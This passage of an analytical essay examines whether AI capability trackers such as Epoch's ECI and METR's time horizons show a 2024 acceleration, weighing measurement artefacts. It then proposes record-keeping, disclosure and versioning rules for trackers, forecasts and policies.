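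This kind of analysis can also find breaks that aren't there. Ho and colleagues used a similar method on an earlier version of the data and found a speed-up of 1.95, just under their threshold of 2. When they ran the method on simulated histories with no acceleration, it detected acceleration 38% of the time on average.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used a stricter test, fitting eight kinds of curve to the early part of each series and checking how well they predicted the later part. Accelerating curves predicted best for the ECI, for METR's time horizons, and for an index that Epoch built from individual mathematics questions. The best predictor overall was a pair of lines, one for reasoning models (those trained to reason at length before answering) and one for all others. Several other accelerating curves did almost as well, so the test supports an acceleration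 but doesn't establish its size. The result also held when Epoch adjusted for more frequent releases, which can make progress look faster than it is.

| Estimate | Earlier rate | Later rate | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, original scale | 0.35 units a year | 0.69 units a year | 1.95 |
| Epoch AI, data to December 2025 | 8.3 points a year | 15.5 points a year | 1.85 |
| Epoch AI, data from September 2026 | 6 points a year (non-reasoning models) | 14 points a year (reasoning models) | 2.2 (from unrounded rates) |
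| METR's original paper, as quoted by Ho and colleagues | doubling every 7 months | doubling every 4 months | 1.75 |
| Epoch AI, fitted to METR's data | – | – | 1.4 |

### Why the break comes before reasoning models

OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024, five months after Epoch's breakpoint. The essay *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* describes the same timing problem for METR's time horizons, dating the faster trend from February or March 2024. Epoch's fit places the break in METR's trend in October, so the date depends heavily on the method.

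Part of the mismatch could come from requiring the two trend lines to meet. If reasoning models brought a sudden jump, connected lines can't show it, and the fitted breakpoint moves earlier instead. Epoch's separate lines from September 2026 are 4.7 points apart on the day o1-preview came out. If extended backwards, they cross in early February 2024, seven months before any reasoning model existed.

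But a jump doesn't explain the whole speed-up, because non-reasoning models also sped up. In Epoch's September data, the highest score among them rose by 1.4 points in the 13 months from GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024), then by 10 points in the next 11 months, to GPT-4.5. Either these models really improved faster, or a point on the index represents a smaller improvement above a score of about 127 than below it.

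### Whether the scale itself is stretched

The second possibility is hard to rule out. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that the ECI chart and METR's chart are essentially the same chart with a transformed vertical axis, and that neither really measures capability. To compare speeds at different times, we'd want an interval scale, on which equal distances stand for equal amounts. The Celsius scale has this property, but nobody has shown that the ECI does.

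Ho and colleagues' conversion between the two measures shows how closely they are related:

time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

*C* is a model's capability on the original scale. Each equal step in *C* multiplies the time horizon by the same factor, so a straight line on a chart of *C* becomes an exponential curve on a chart of time horizon. Both are legitimate ways to draw the data, and we can't tell from either which steps are equal in capability.

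If a revised index counted every point above 127 as about half a point, the later rate would fall from 15.5 points a year to about 8. The acceleration would disappear, even though every model would keep the same rank.

That revision needs a sharp bend in the scale at almost exactly the score that the record had reached in April 2024, which would be an odd coincidence. A smooth change of scale can't remove a sudden change of speed. If *f* converts old scores to new ones, then

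speed on new scale = f′(C) × speed on old scale

Stretching the scale multiplies the speeds just before and just after a sudden break by the same factor, f′(C), so their ratio doesn't change. But a smooth stretch could hide or create a gradual acceleration, and 17 records are too few to tell a sudden break from a gradual change. Epoch AI also acknowledges that real accelerations might be more gradual than its single-breakpoint method assumes.

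Some of the speed-up measured in 2024 probably came from unevenness in METR's scale. Fithian found that tasks between about 2 and 30 minutes long hardly differ in difficulty for AI, and the record time horizon crossed much of that range in 2024, just as the trend steepened. On METR's old task suite, horizons rose from 6.6 minutes for GPT-4 Turbo in April to 39 minutes for o1 in December, doubling every 98 days.

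The doubling time stayed below the earlier seven months after models passed 30 minutes, whereas growth should have slowed if the scale were the whole explanation. From o1 to Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, the doubling time was 119 days. Ending with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released five days before Opus 4.5, gives 165 days, so the estimate depends heavily on the choice of final model.

### Similar tasks in both trackers

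The two trackers are only partly independent, because both are biased towards programming and mathematics. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence of a real speed-up than it would be if they were fully independent. Epoch points out that developers have deliberately targeted these two fields. Programs can check answers in both automatically, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for succeeding.

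Trackers built from benchmarks also tend to focus on skills that are about to improve because, as METR explains, benchmark developers mostly write tasks that models can't do yet but may be able to do within a year or two. This should make progress look faster in every period. It would create an apparent acceleration only if the effect grew around 2024, which is possible because AI developers began using much more reinforcement learning on gradable tasks at about that time.

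Even then, the models would have become better at gradable tasks, so the speed-up on those tasks would be real. But *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* gives a reason to doubt that progress on other tasks sped up equally. Most people score almost perfectly on abstract puzzles and close to chance on GPQA-type questions, while many models do the opposite, so no single number can rank people and models correctly on both. A single rate of progress can likewise combine skills that sped up with skills that didn't.

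Epoch found one possible example in its fourth series, based on the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML V2, which showed no acceleration in progress. The benchmark gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training hasn't focused on. However, Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change in the trend.

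### How wrong the long tasks would have to be

The strongest models are the hardest for METR to measure. As of March 2026, its suite had no task longer than 30 hours, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The central estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

METR never timed people on most of the long tasks. It estimated how long people would take, and calculates that 80% of its estimates are within a factor of four of the true time. Because the estimates are noisy, those for the tasks rated longest are likely to be too high, which would inflate the time horizons of the best models and make recent progress look too fast. METR's Tom Cunningham has warned that a systematic error in these estimates could distort the measured acceleration in 2025.

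We can work out how large the error would have to be. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 has a horizon of 3.6 minutes on METR's current suite, and Opus 4.6 came out 27 months later. If horizons had kept doubling every seven months, Opus 4.6 would have reached about 52 minutes. Its measured 12 hours would have to be 14 times too long for there to have been no speed-up. (GPT-4's figure predates METR's fitting correction, which affected older models less.)

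The known measurement errors are far too small to explain the speed-up. When METR counted every task longer than eight hours as eight hours, recent models' time horizons fell by 10–15%. In a much harsher check on Opus 4.6's horizon, METR removed the public tasks and adjusted for noise in the task lengths. Four different curves then gave horizons between 5 hours 9 minutes and 5 hours 36 minutes, about six times what the old trend predicts. METR considers the noise adjustment very uncertain, but the adjustment would have to be wrong by a large factor to remove the acceleration.

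The projection also depends on the starting point. On the old suite, the same version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 8.5 minutes, and extending the old trend from there gives about two hours. That is still well below five hours, but the gap is much smaller.

These corrections change the slope. A rise from 3.6 minutes to 12 hours means a doubling every 108 days, while a rise from 3.6 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes means one every 127 days. METR's data therefore support a speed-up under all these assumptions, but not a doubling time precise to the week.

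### Mathematical proofs and real work

Some evidence doesn't depend on a tracker. In 2026, AI models produced computer-checked proofs of long-open mathematical problems, and OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra with helping to solve several. Index weights and faulty answer keys don't affect whether such a proof is correct, and the models couldn't have memorised the solutions because nobody had found them.

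Each proof shows that an AI system had reached a certain level by a certain date, given the computing power and human help it received. This is strong evidence that recent gains are not only measurement artefacts. It is much weaker evidence of how fast AI is improving, because a proof marks one point in time and calculating a rate requires at least two comparable points.

A burst of solved problems can come from steady progress. Suppose a model's ability starts at 100 and rises steadily by 10 points a year. If two open problems need an ability of 110, three need 120 and thirty need 130, the model will solve two in the first year, three in the second and thirty in the third. More attempts or a larger computing budget could also produce a burst, and failed attempts often go unpublished.

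To measure the rate of progress, researchers could choose a list of open problems in advance and give every new model the same budget to work on them. Whenever a model solved one, they could give older models the same problem and budget, to see whether the solution came from a better model or just from more effort spent on the problem. The older models would need to run without web access so they couldn't look up the new proof.

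Results from ordinary work are less impressive. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports a November 2026 test of six models on tasks from Epoch's staff. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which top the ECI. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November update, models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

These failures show that a high index score is a poor guide to whether a model can do a particular job. Like proofs, they don't show how quickly models have improved, since a model could have gone from hopeless to nearly adequate at such work in a year and still fail.

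### The estimates from autumn 2026

The newest data fit a faster trend that began around 2024, with little sign of a second speed-up before autumn 2026. Epoch AI says the record for reasoning models has risen in a straight line since September 2024. Its figures imply a gain of about 15 points a year both from o1-mini to GPT-5 and from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Claude Opus 4.6 was only slightly above METR's trend at the 50% success rate, and on it or slightly below at 80%.

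*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that, as of November, METR's time horizons were doubling every 3.6 months (about 110 days) and GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take people about a working week. That doubling time is longer than the 89 days METR found in January for models since 2024. The difference isn't evidence of a slowdown, because METR has since added much longer tasks and the two figures may cover different periods.

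METR has also estimated that in October 2026 Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR wouldn't be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Globaia describes the assessment as subjective, mostly redacted and limited to one company. The assessment also relies partly on Anthropic's own version of the ECI, so it is not an independent check on the trackers. It could still be right about a recent acceleration that Epoch's data to August would miss, especially since the assessment covers unreleased models.

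The ECI record of 174 in November could be an early sign of such an acceleration. Epoch's September trend line predicted about 168 for the middle of that month, and 174 is at the very top of its 90% prediction interval. But Epoch switched to its new statistical model on 4 November, so the score and the trend line probably come from different methods. A simple check is to compare GPT-5.5 Pro's current score with its 161.7 in the September data. A rise of several points would mean that much of the apparent jump comes from the new method, while little or no change would strengthen the case for a new acceleration.

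## Rules that trackers can adopt

Readers could skip most of the checks described in the earlier sections if trackers kept better records of changes to their measurements. Publishers of economic statistics and financial benchmarks faced the same problem decades ago, and trackers can adopt many of their solutions.

### Two older systems

The US Bureau of Economic Analysis estimates each quarter's economic output three times as more data arrive, then revises those estimates in yearly updates. It announces the release dates in advance, so nobody can time a release based on whether the figure is good or bad. The St. Louis Fed archives the figures as they stood on past dates, which lets researchers see what people knew at the time.

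The consumer price index follows a different rule because pensions and contracts depend on it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics treats its main index as final on publication and changes old figures only to correct errors. For researchers who need a consistent trend, it publishes a second series that recalculates inflation back to 1978 with current methods.

The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), an association of the world's market regulators, published its Principles for Financial Benchmarks in 2013. Banks had been submitting false figures for LIBOR, an interest rate that determined payments on trillions of dollars of contracts. Under the principles, a benchmark's administrator should define which changes to the method are material, announce them in advance with reasons, and give users time to comment. The administrator should then publish a summary of the comments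 and its response.

### Version numbers

Attaching a version number to every score keeps readers from combining scores produced by different methods. It takes almost no effort, and it is most useful when the number indicates whether an update is expected to change scores. Epoch AI does this for SWE-bench Verified. Version 2.0.0 was the February 2026 upgrade that raised scores. The next three updates, 2.0.1 to 2.0.3, changed software and tools, and Epoch noted each time that it didn't expect existing scores to change.

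Artificial Analysis also numbers every version of its index, but the version numbers are a poor guide to how much scores change. A patch, version 4.1.1, raised one model's score by 2.7 points, and a minor release, version 4.2, opened a four-point gap between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, which had been tied.

METR introduced the label "Time Horizon 1.1" in January 2026. In March it corrected its curve-fitting mistake, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, but it kept the label. The label can therefore refer to two sets of figures, and anyone citing it has to add a date. Calling the corrected set 1.1.1 would have avoided this.

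Epoch AI's description of its method for the ECI gives no version number for the index. The *Overview* gives the number of benchmarks as 41, while Epoch AI's list of them has 59. A version number on each page would let readers see which one is out of date.

### Changelogs and correction notices

Trackers can keep a dated changelog so that readers can check whether a jump in scores coincides with a revision. Each entry should give the date, the change and its expected effect on scores. Entries take little time to write, but publishers often leave out important details. For example, Epoch AI recorded in May 2025 that it had clarified its criterion for labelling a model as "frontier", but did not give the old or new wording.

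Artificial Analysis dates its versions only by month, although four of them began in September 2026. Its version history also omits at least one change. When Artificial Analysis announced version 4.2, it said it had re-anchored the Elo scales of GDPval-AA and AA-Briefcase, but the entry for 4.2 doesn't list this.

Mistakes need a fuller explanation than routine changes, because people may already have relied on the wrong figures. METR's handling of its fitting error is a good example. Its update list records the correction on 3 March in one line, with no figures. On 20 March, METR published the faulty formula, the size of the error and its different effects on weak and strong models. It then tried more than ten other ways of fitting the curve, because one mistake could mean there were others. This kind of notice takes staff time and causes some embarrassment, but without it, people who see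 a horizon fall can't tell whether METR corrected an error or changed what it measures.

### Permanent vintages

A tracker should keep every set of figures it has published, even after replacing them. Otherwise nobody can check an old claim, as happened when Artificial Analysis overwrote the original scores in its article on GPT-6 Astra. METR still shows its Time Horizon 1.0 figures beside the current ones, and Epoch AI keeps the first version of FrontierMath available.

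Outsiders can take some of these precautions when trackers don't. Raschka's catalogue of models has a separate entry for each version of the Artificial Analysis index. If a model has no score on version 5.0, the catalogue lists the score as missing instead of carrying over the one from version 4.3.2.

Storing past versions of a tracker's figures is cheap. The main drawback is that people may cite outdated figures by mistake, but a notice on each old page with a link to the current one largely prevents this. ARC Prize reserves the right to unlist old models, which would keep its leaderboard short but could remove the starting point of a trend. Moving those models to an archive page would preserve it.

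### An overlap period with both methods

When a tracker changes its method, it should score several anchor models under both the old and new methods and publish all the results, so readers can see how much of a jump comes from the change. This rule takes the most work to follow. METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a new model, so re-running ten anchor models would be a substantial project even if each one went faster.

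ARC Prize has decided to publish ARC-AGI-3 results under two labelled harnesses, which is a permanent form of overlap. It explains that one harness shows how models compare through a common interface, while the other shows how well each model does with its developer's own memory features. Neither result corrects the other, so ARC Prize has good reason to keep both.

A tracker with little money can begin by running both harnesses at one effort level. At retail prices, the 12 runs behind Astra's results cost about $358,500. Running both harnesses only at maximum effort would have cost about $43,400 and still shown a 36-point difference. ARC Prize promised in September to report both harnesses from then on, but its testing policy states only that it "may" do so.

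### A revision calendar

If a tracker can change its method at any time, its staff may do so because a result looks wrong. Even if they don't, outsiders can reasonably suspect it, as some did when Artificial Analysis released version 4.2 the day after GPT-6 Astra's launch. None of the four trackers' methodologies gives dates for future revisions.

A tracker could revise its index on the first Monday of each quarter, and publish the new tests, weights and formula before running any new models on the tests. It could still correct errors at any time. Under this schedule, an outdated index would stay in use for some weeks longer. To limit the effect of this delay, the tracker could publish the new index as a preview as soon as it is ready, and make it the main index on the scheduled date.

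### Stored transcripts and code

If a tracker stores full transcripts, it can regrade old answers when a grader changes, without rerunning the models. If it also records the exact version of the code behind each run, others can find out whether a difference between two scores came from the software.

Epoch AI publishes logs for most of the benchmarks it runs, and blocks bots from reading them so that the answers don't end up in training data. It withholds the logs for FrontierMath's private questions and, because of copyright, those for MATH Level 5. It does not yet publish the exact code behind each run. *A more systematic and transparent AI benchmarking hub* (2025) reported that Epoch already linked each run to its code version internally and planned to publish the links soon. Epoch's FAQ still describes this as a plan, and says the code available for now is "extremely close" to what Epoch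 ran.

### How the four trackers compare

METR's column describes its practice as of September 2026. A dash means that the tracker's methodology doesn't cover the point.

| Practice | Epoch AI | METR | Artificial Analysis | ARC Prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version numbers | on its benchmarks, but not the ECI | 1.0 and 1.1 | on every index version | on benchmarks; harnesses have names |
| Changelog | by day for benchmarks; none for the ECI method | by day | by month | none for its testing policy |
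| Old figures | keeps FrontierMath v1 | keeps 1.0 beside 1.1 | overwrote some launch scores | may unlist old models |
| Overlap | re-ran key models | re-estimated 14 of 33 models | some older models have no 5.0 score | ran Astra under both harnesses |
| Revision dates | – | – | – | new benchmark roughly every year |
| Transcripts and code | most logs; approximate code | raw data and analysis code | prompts and settings | replays and harness code |
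| Private tests | all but 12 of 338 FrontierMath problems | 194 of 228 tasks | 60% of the index by weight | semi-private and private sets |
| Money from AI developers | OpenAI and Google DeepMind | – | – | donations and computing credits |

### Where the older rules stop working

AI trackers can easily adopt version numbers, changelogs, vintages and correction notices, because these only record what a tracker has done. Long consultations are harder to adopt because AI indexes can change so often. Artificial Analysis published eight versions of its index between June and November 2026, and version 4.1.1 lasted 29 days. By the end of a two-month consultation that began the day 4.1.1 was released, four newer versions would have come out.

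A shorter notice period could still work. Artificial Analysis had been preparing parts of version 5 for months, so announcing its planned tests and weights two weeks ahead would hardly have delayed the release. A tracker also has to consult everyone at once, because any developer that received the details first would have an advantage. It should ask for comments on the weights and scoring rules without revealing private tasks.

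Trackers could run old AI models on likely future tests while those models are still available, even before deciding whether to adopt the tests. Statistical offices can often recalculate an old figure from stored survey answers, but trackers can't run a new test on a withdrawn model.

Some revisions aim to improve the estimate of a fixed quantity, as when statisticians revise last quarter's output. METR's fitting correction was of this type, so it made sense to replace the old figures. But when a tracker replaces a knowledge test with a test of office work, it changes what it measures without making the old scores wrong, so it should start a new series.

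This matters most when models come close to the maximum score. If a tracker keeps a saturated test, it can no longer distinguish the best models, but if it replaces the test, it can't compare new results with old ones. A tracker could avoid both problems by publishing two indexes, as in the American price series. Artificial Analysis has begun to do this by offering its main index to people choosing a model today and its Progress Index for long-term comparisons.

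Trackers can also state where a measurement stops being reliable. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it included a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The notice doesn't show how capable the strongest models are, but it discourages false precision until harder tasks are ready.

### Private tests

Developers can't train on questions they have never seen, but keeping questions private also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in them. FrontierMath's answer key had errors for more than a year, and few people outside Epoch AI and OpenAI could have noticed them. Publishing the tasks doesn't guarantee that anyone will check them, though. SWE-bench Verified's faulty tests were public for about as long before OpenAI audited them.

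Some tests are only partly private. CritPt publishes its questions but not its solutions, so people can still check whether the questions make sense. AA-Briefcase has a public sample. METR has published 34 of its 228 tasks, with a request not to train on them. When Claude Opus 4.6 did unusually well on some of these tasks, METR could rely only on Anthropic's word and some simple checks for memorisation to judge whether the model had been trained on them.

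ARC Prize calls its main test set semi-private because it has to send the tasks to the companies whose models it tests. It forbids them from keeping the data, and it replaces the whole benchmark roughly once a year. It also tracks the gap between public and semi-private scores, since a shrinking gap can mean the semi-private tasks have leaked. This check stops being useful near the top of the scale, because if a model scores 98% on one set and 99% on the other, the gap is small whether or not anything leaked.

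A tracker can make a private test easier to trust by publishing its hash, a short code computed from the test file. Any edit to the file changes the hash, so an auditor who later sees the test can confirm that nobody has altered it since the hash was published. The hash can't show whether the answers are right, so the auditor should also check a random sample of tasks and publish the error rate.

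### Developers' money and early access

Good tests are expensive, and AI developers have money and a reason to want them. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owns them and can see the solutions to all but a holdout set. Epoch kept the right to test any model and publish the results. Without a developer's money, FrontierMath might have been smaller or come out later.

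The arrangement still damaged trust. In *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a LessWrong discussion, one commenter called it an "incredibly obvious conflict of interest". The scores on the holdout problems don't clearly show that OpenAI's models benefited. But Epoch AI's *What is Epoch* acknowledges that OpenAI's exclusive access reduced confidence in those models' results, and that Epoch made a mistake in how it disclosed the funding. Epoch has promised to keep ownership of future benchmarks and offer all AI companies equal access to them.

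Google DeepMind funded the paper behind the ECI, and some DeepMind researchers helped write it. This is a milder conflict than a developer owning the questions, because Epoch has full rights over the index and publishes the code. Investors can also create conflicts. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, an article from Andrew Ng's company DeepLearning.AI, discloses that Ng has invested in Artificial Analysis. Trackers should list such ties beside their results, where users of the scores will see them.

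ARC Prize has the most detailed safeguards of the four. It names its donors, and staff or board members with an interest in a company take no part in decisions about testing it. Three academics review its methods, though not every result. These safeguards matter because testing is expensive, which gives ARC Prize a strong reason to accept computing credits from the companies it tests.

Exceptions can weaken these rules. ARC Prize published Astra's 12 runs, all over its own $10,000 limit, but gave no reason for the exception in its report. There may well be a good reason, which it could have explained in one sentence.

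Early access to a model lets a tracker publish on launch day, but a developer might try to delay a bad result. ARC Prize doesn't let sponsors delay results, and publishes them no more than 30 days after a model's release. But this deadline doesn't cover models that are never released, so a developer could test several versions and release only the best, as companies did on Chatbot Arena. Trackers could reveal this without naming the models by publishing how many unreleased models they tested for each company.

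### Citing a tracker in a forecast or a policy

A forecast that depends on a tracker should name the tracker version and explain what happens if the method changes. The Manifold market on the highest ECI of 2026 will use Epoch's latest official scores at the end of the year. If the scores "change their meaning", which the rules don't define, the person who settles the market may adjust them or declare the question ambiguous.

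That gap could now decide the market's outcome. Epoch switched to a new statistical model on 4 November, and that month's record of 174 is one point below the boundary between two of the market's possible answers, 170–175 and 175–180. A small change to the scale could change who wins even if the AI models stay the same. The market also matches a question in a survey promoted by AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, so the same change could affect how accurate those forecasts appear.

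A clearer rule would use the scoring method in force when the market opened. If Epoch stopped publishing scores under that method, the rule could require converting the new scores with at least five anchor models, and refunding everyone if the conversion's uncertainty range included a boundary between outcomes. IOSCO similarly advises users of financial benchmarks to put a fallback in their contracts.

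Policies need a different rule, because a bet has to end but a safety requirement should follow the best available measurement. Suppose a law requires extra safeguards for models with a time horizon above 10 hours. A 20% downward correction would lower a model's horizon from 12 hours to 9.6 and exempt it. That might be the right result if the old figure was wrong, but if the tracker had changed its tasks, the regulator would have to decide whether 10 hours still marked the same level of risk.

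The law should therefore name a version and require the regulator to review the threshold soon after each revision. Existing safeguards should stay in place until that review is done. The law should also not rely on a single number, because with METR's usual error margins, a 12-hour estimate may be compatible with anything from 6 to 24 hours.

### A release checklist

Before publishing a revision, a tracker should:

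1. Give it a new version number and an exact date.
2. List every change, with its expected effect on scores.
3. Publish the tests, weights and formula before running new models on them.
4. Score at least five unchanged models, from weak to strong, under both methods.
5. Re-score every other model it can, and mark those it can't.
6. Label each score with its harness, reasoning effort and source.
7. Archive the old figures, transcripts and code.
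8. Disclose funding, credits, early access and any exceptions to its own rules.
9. Break the trend line at the revision, unless it has linked the two series and shown the uncertainty.
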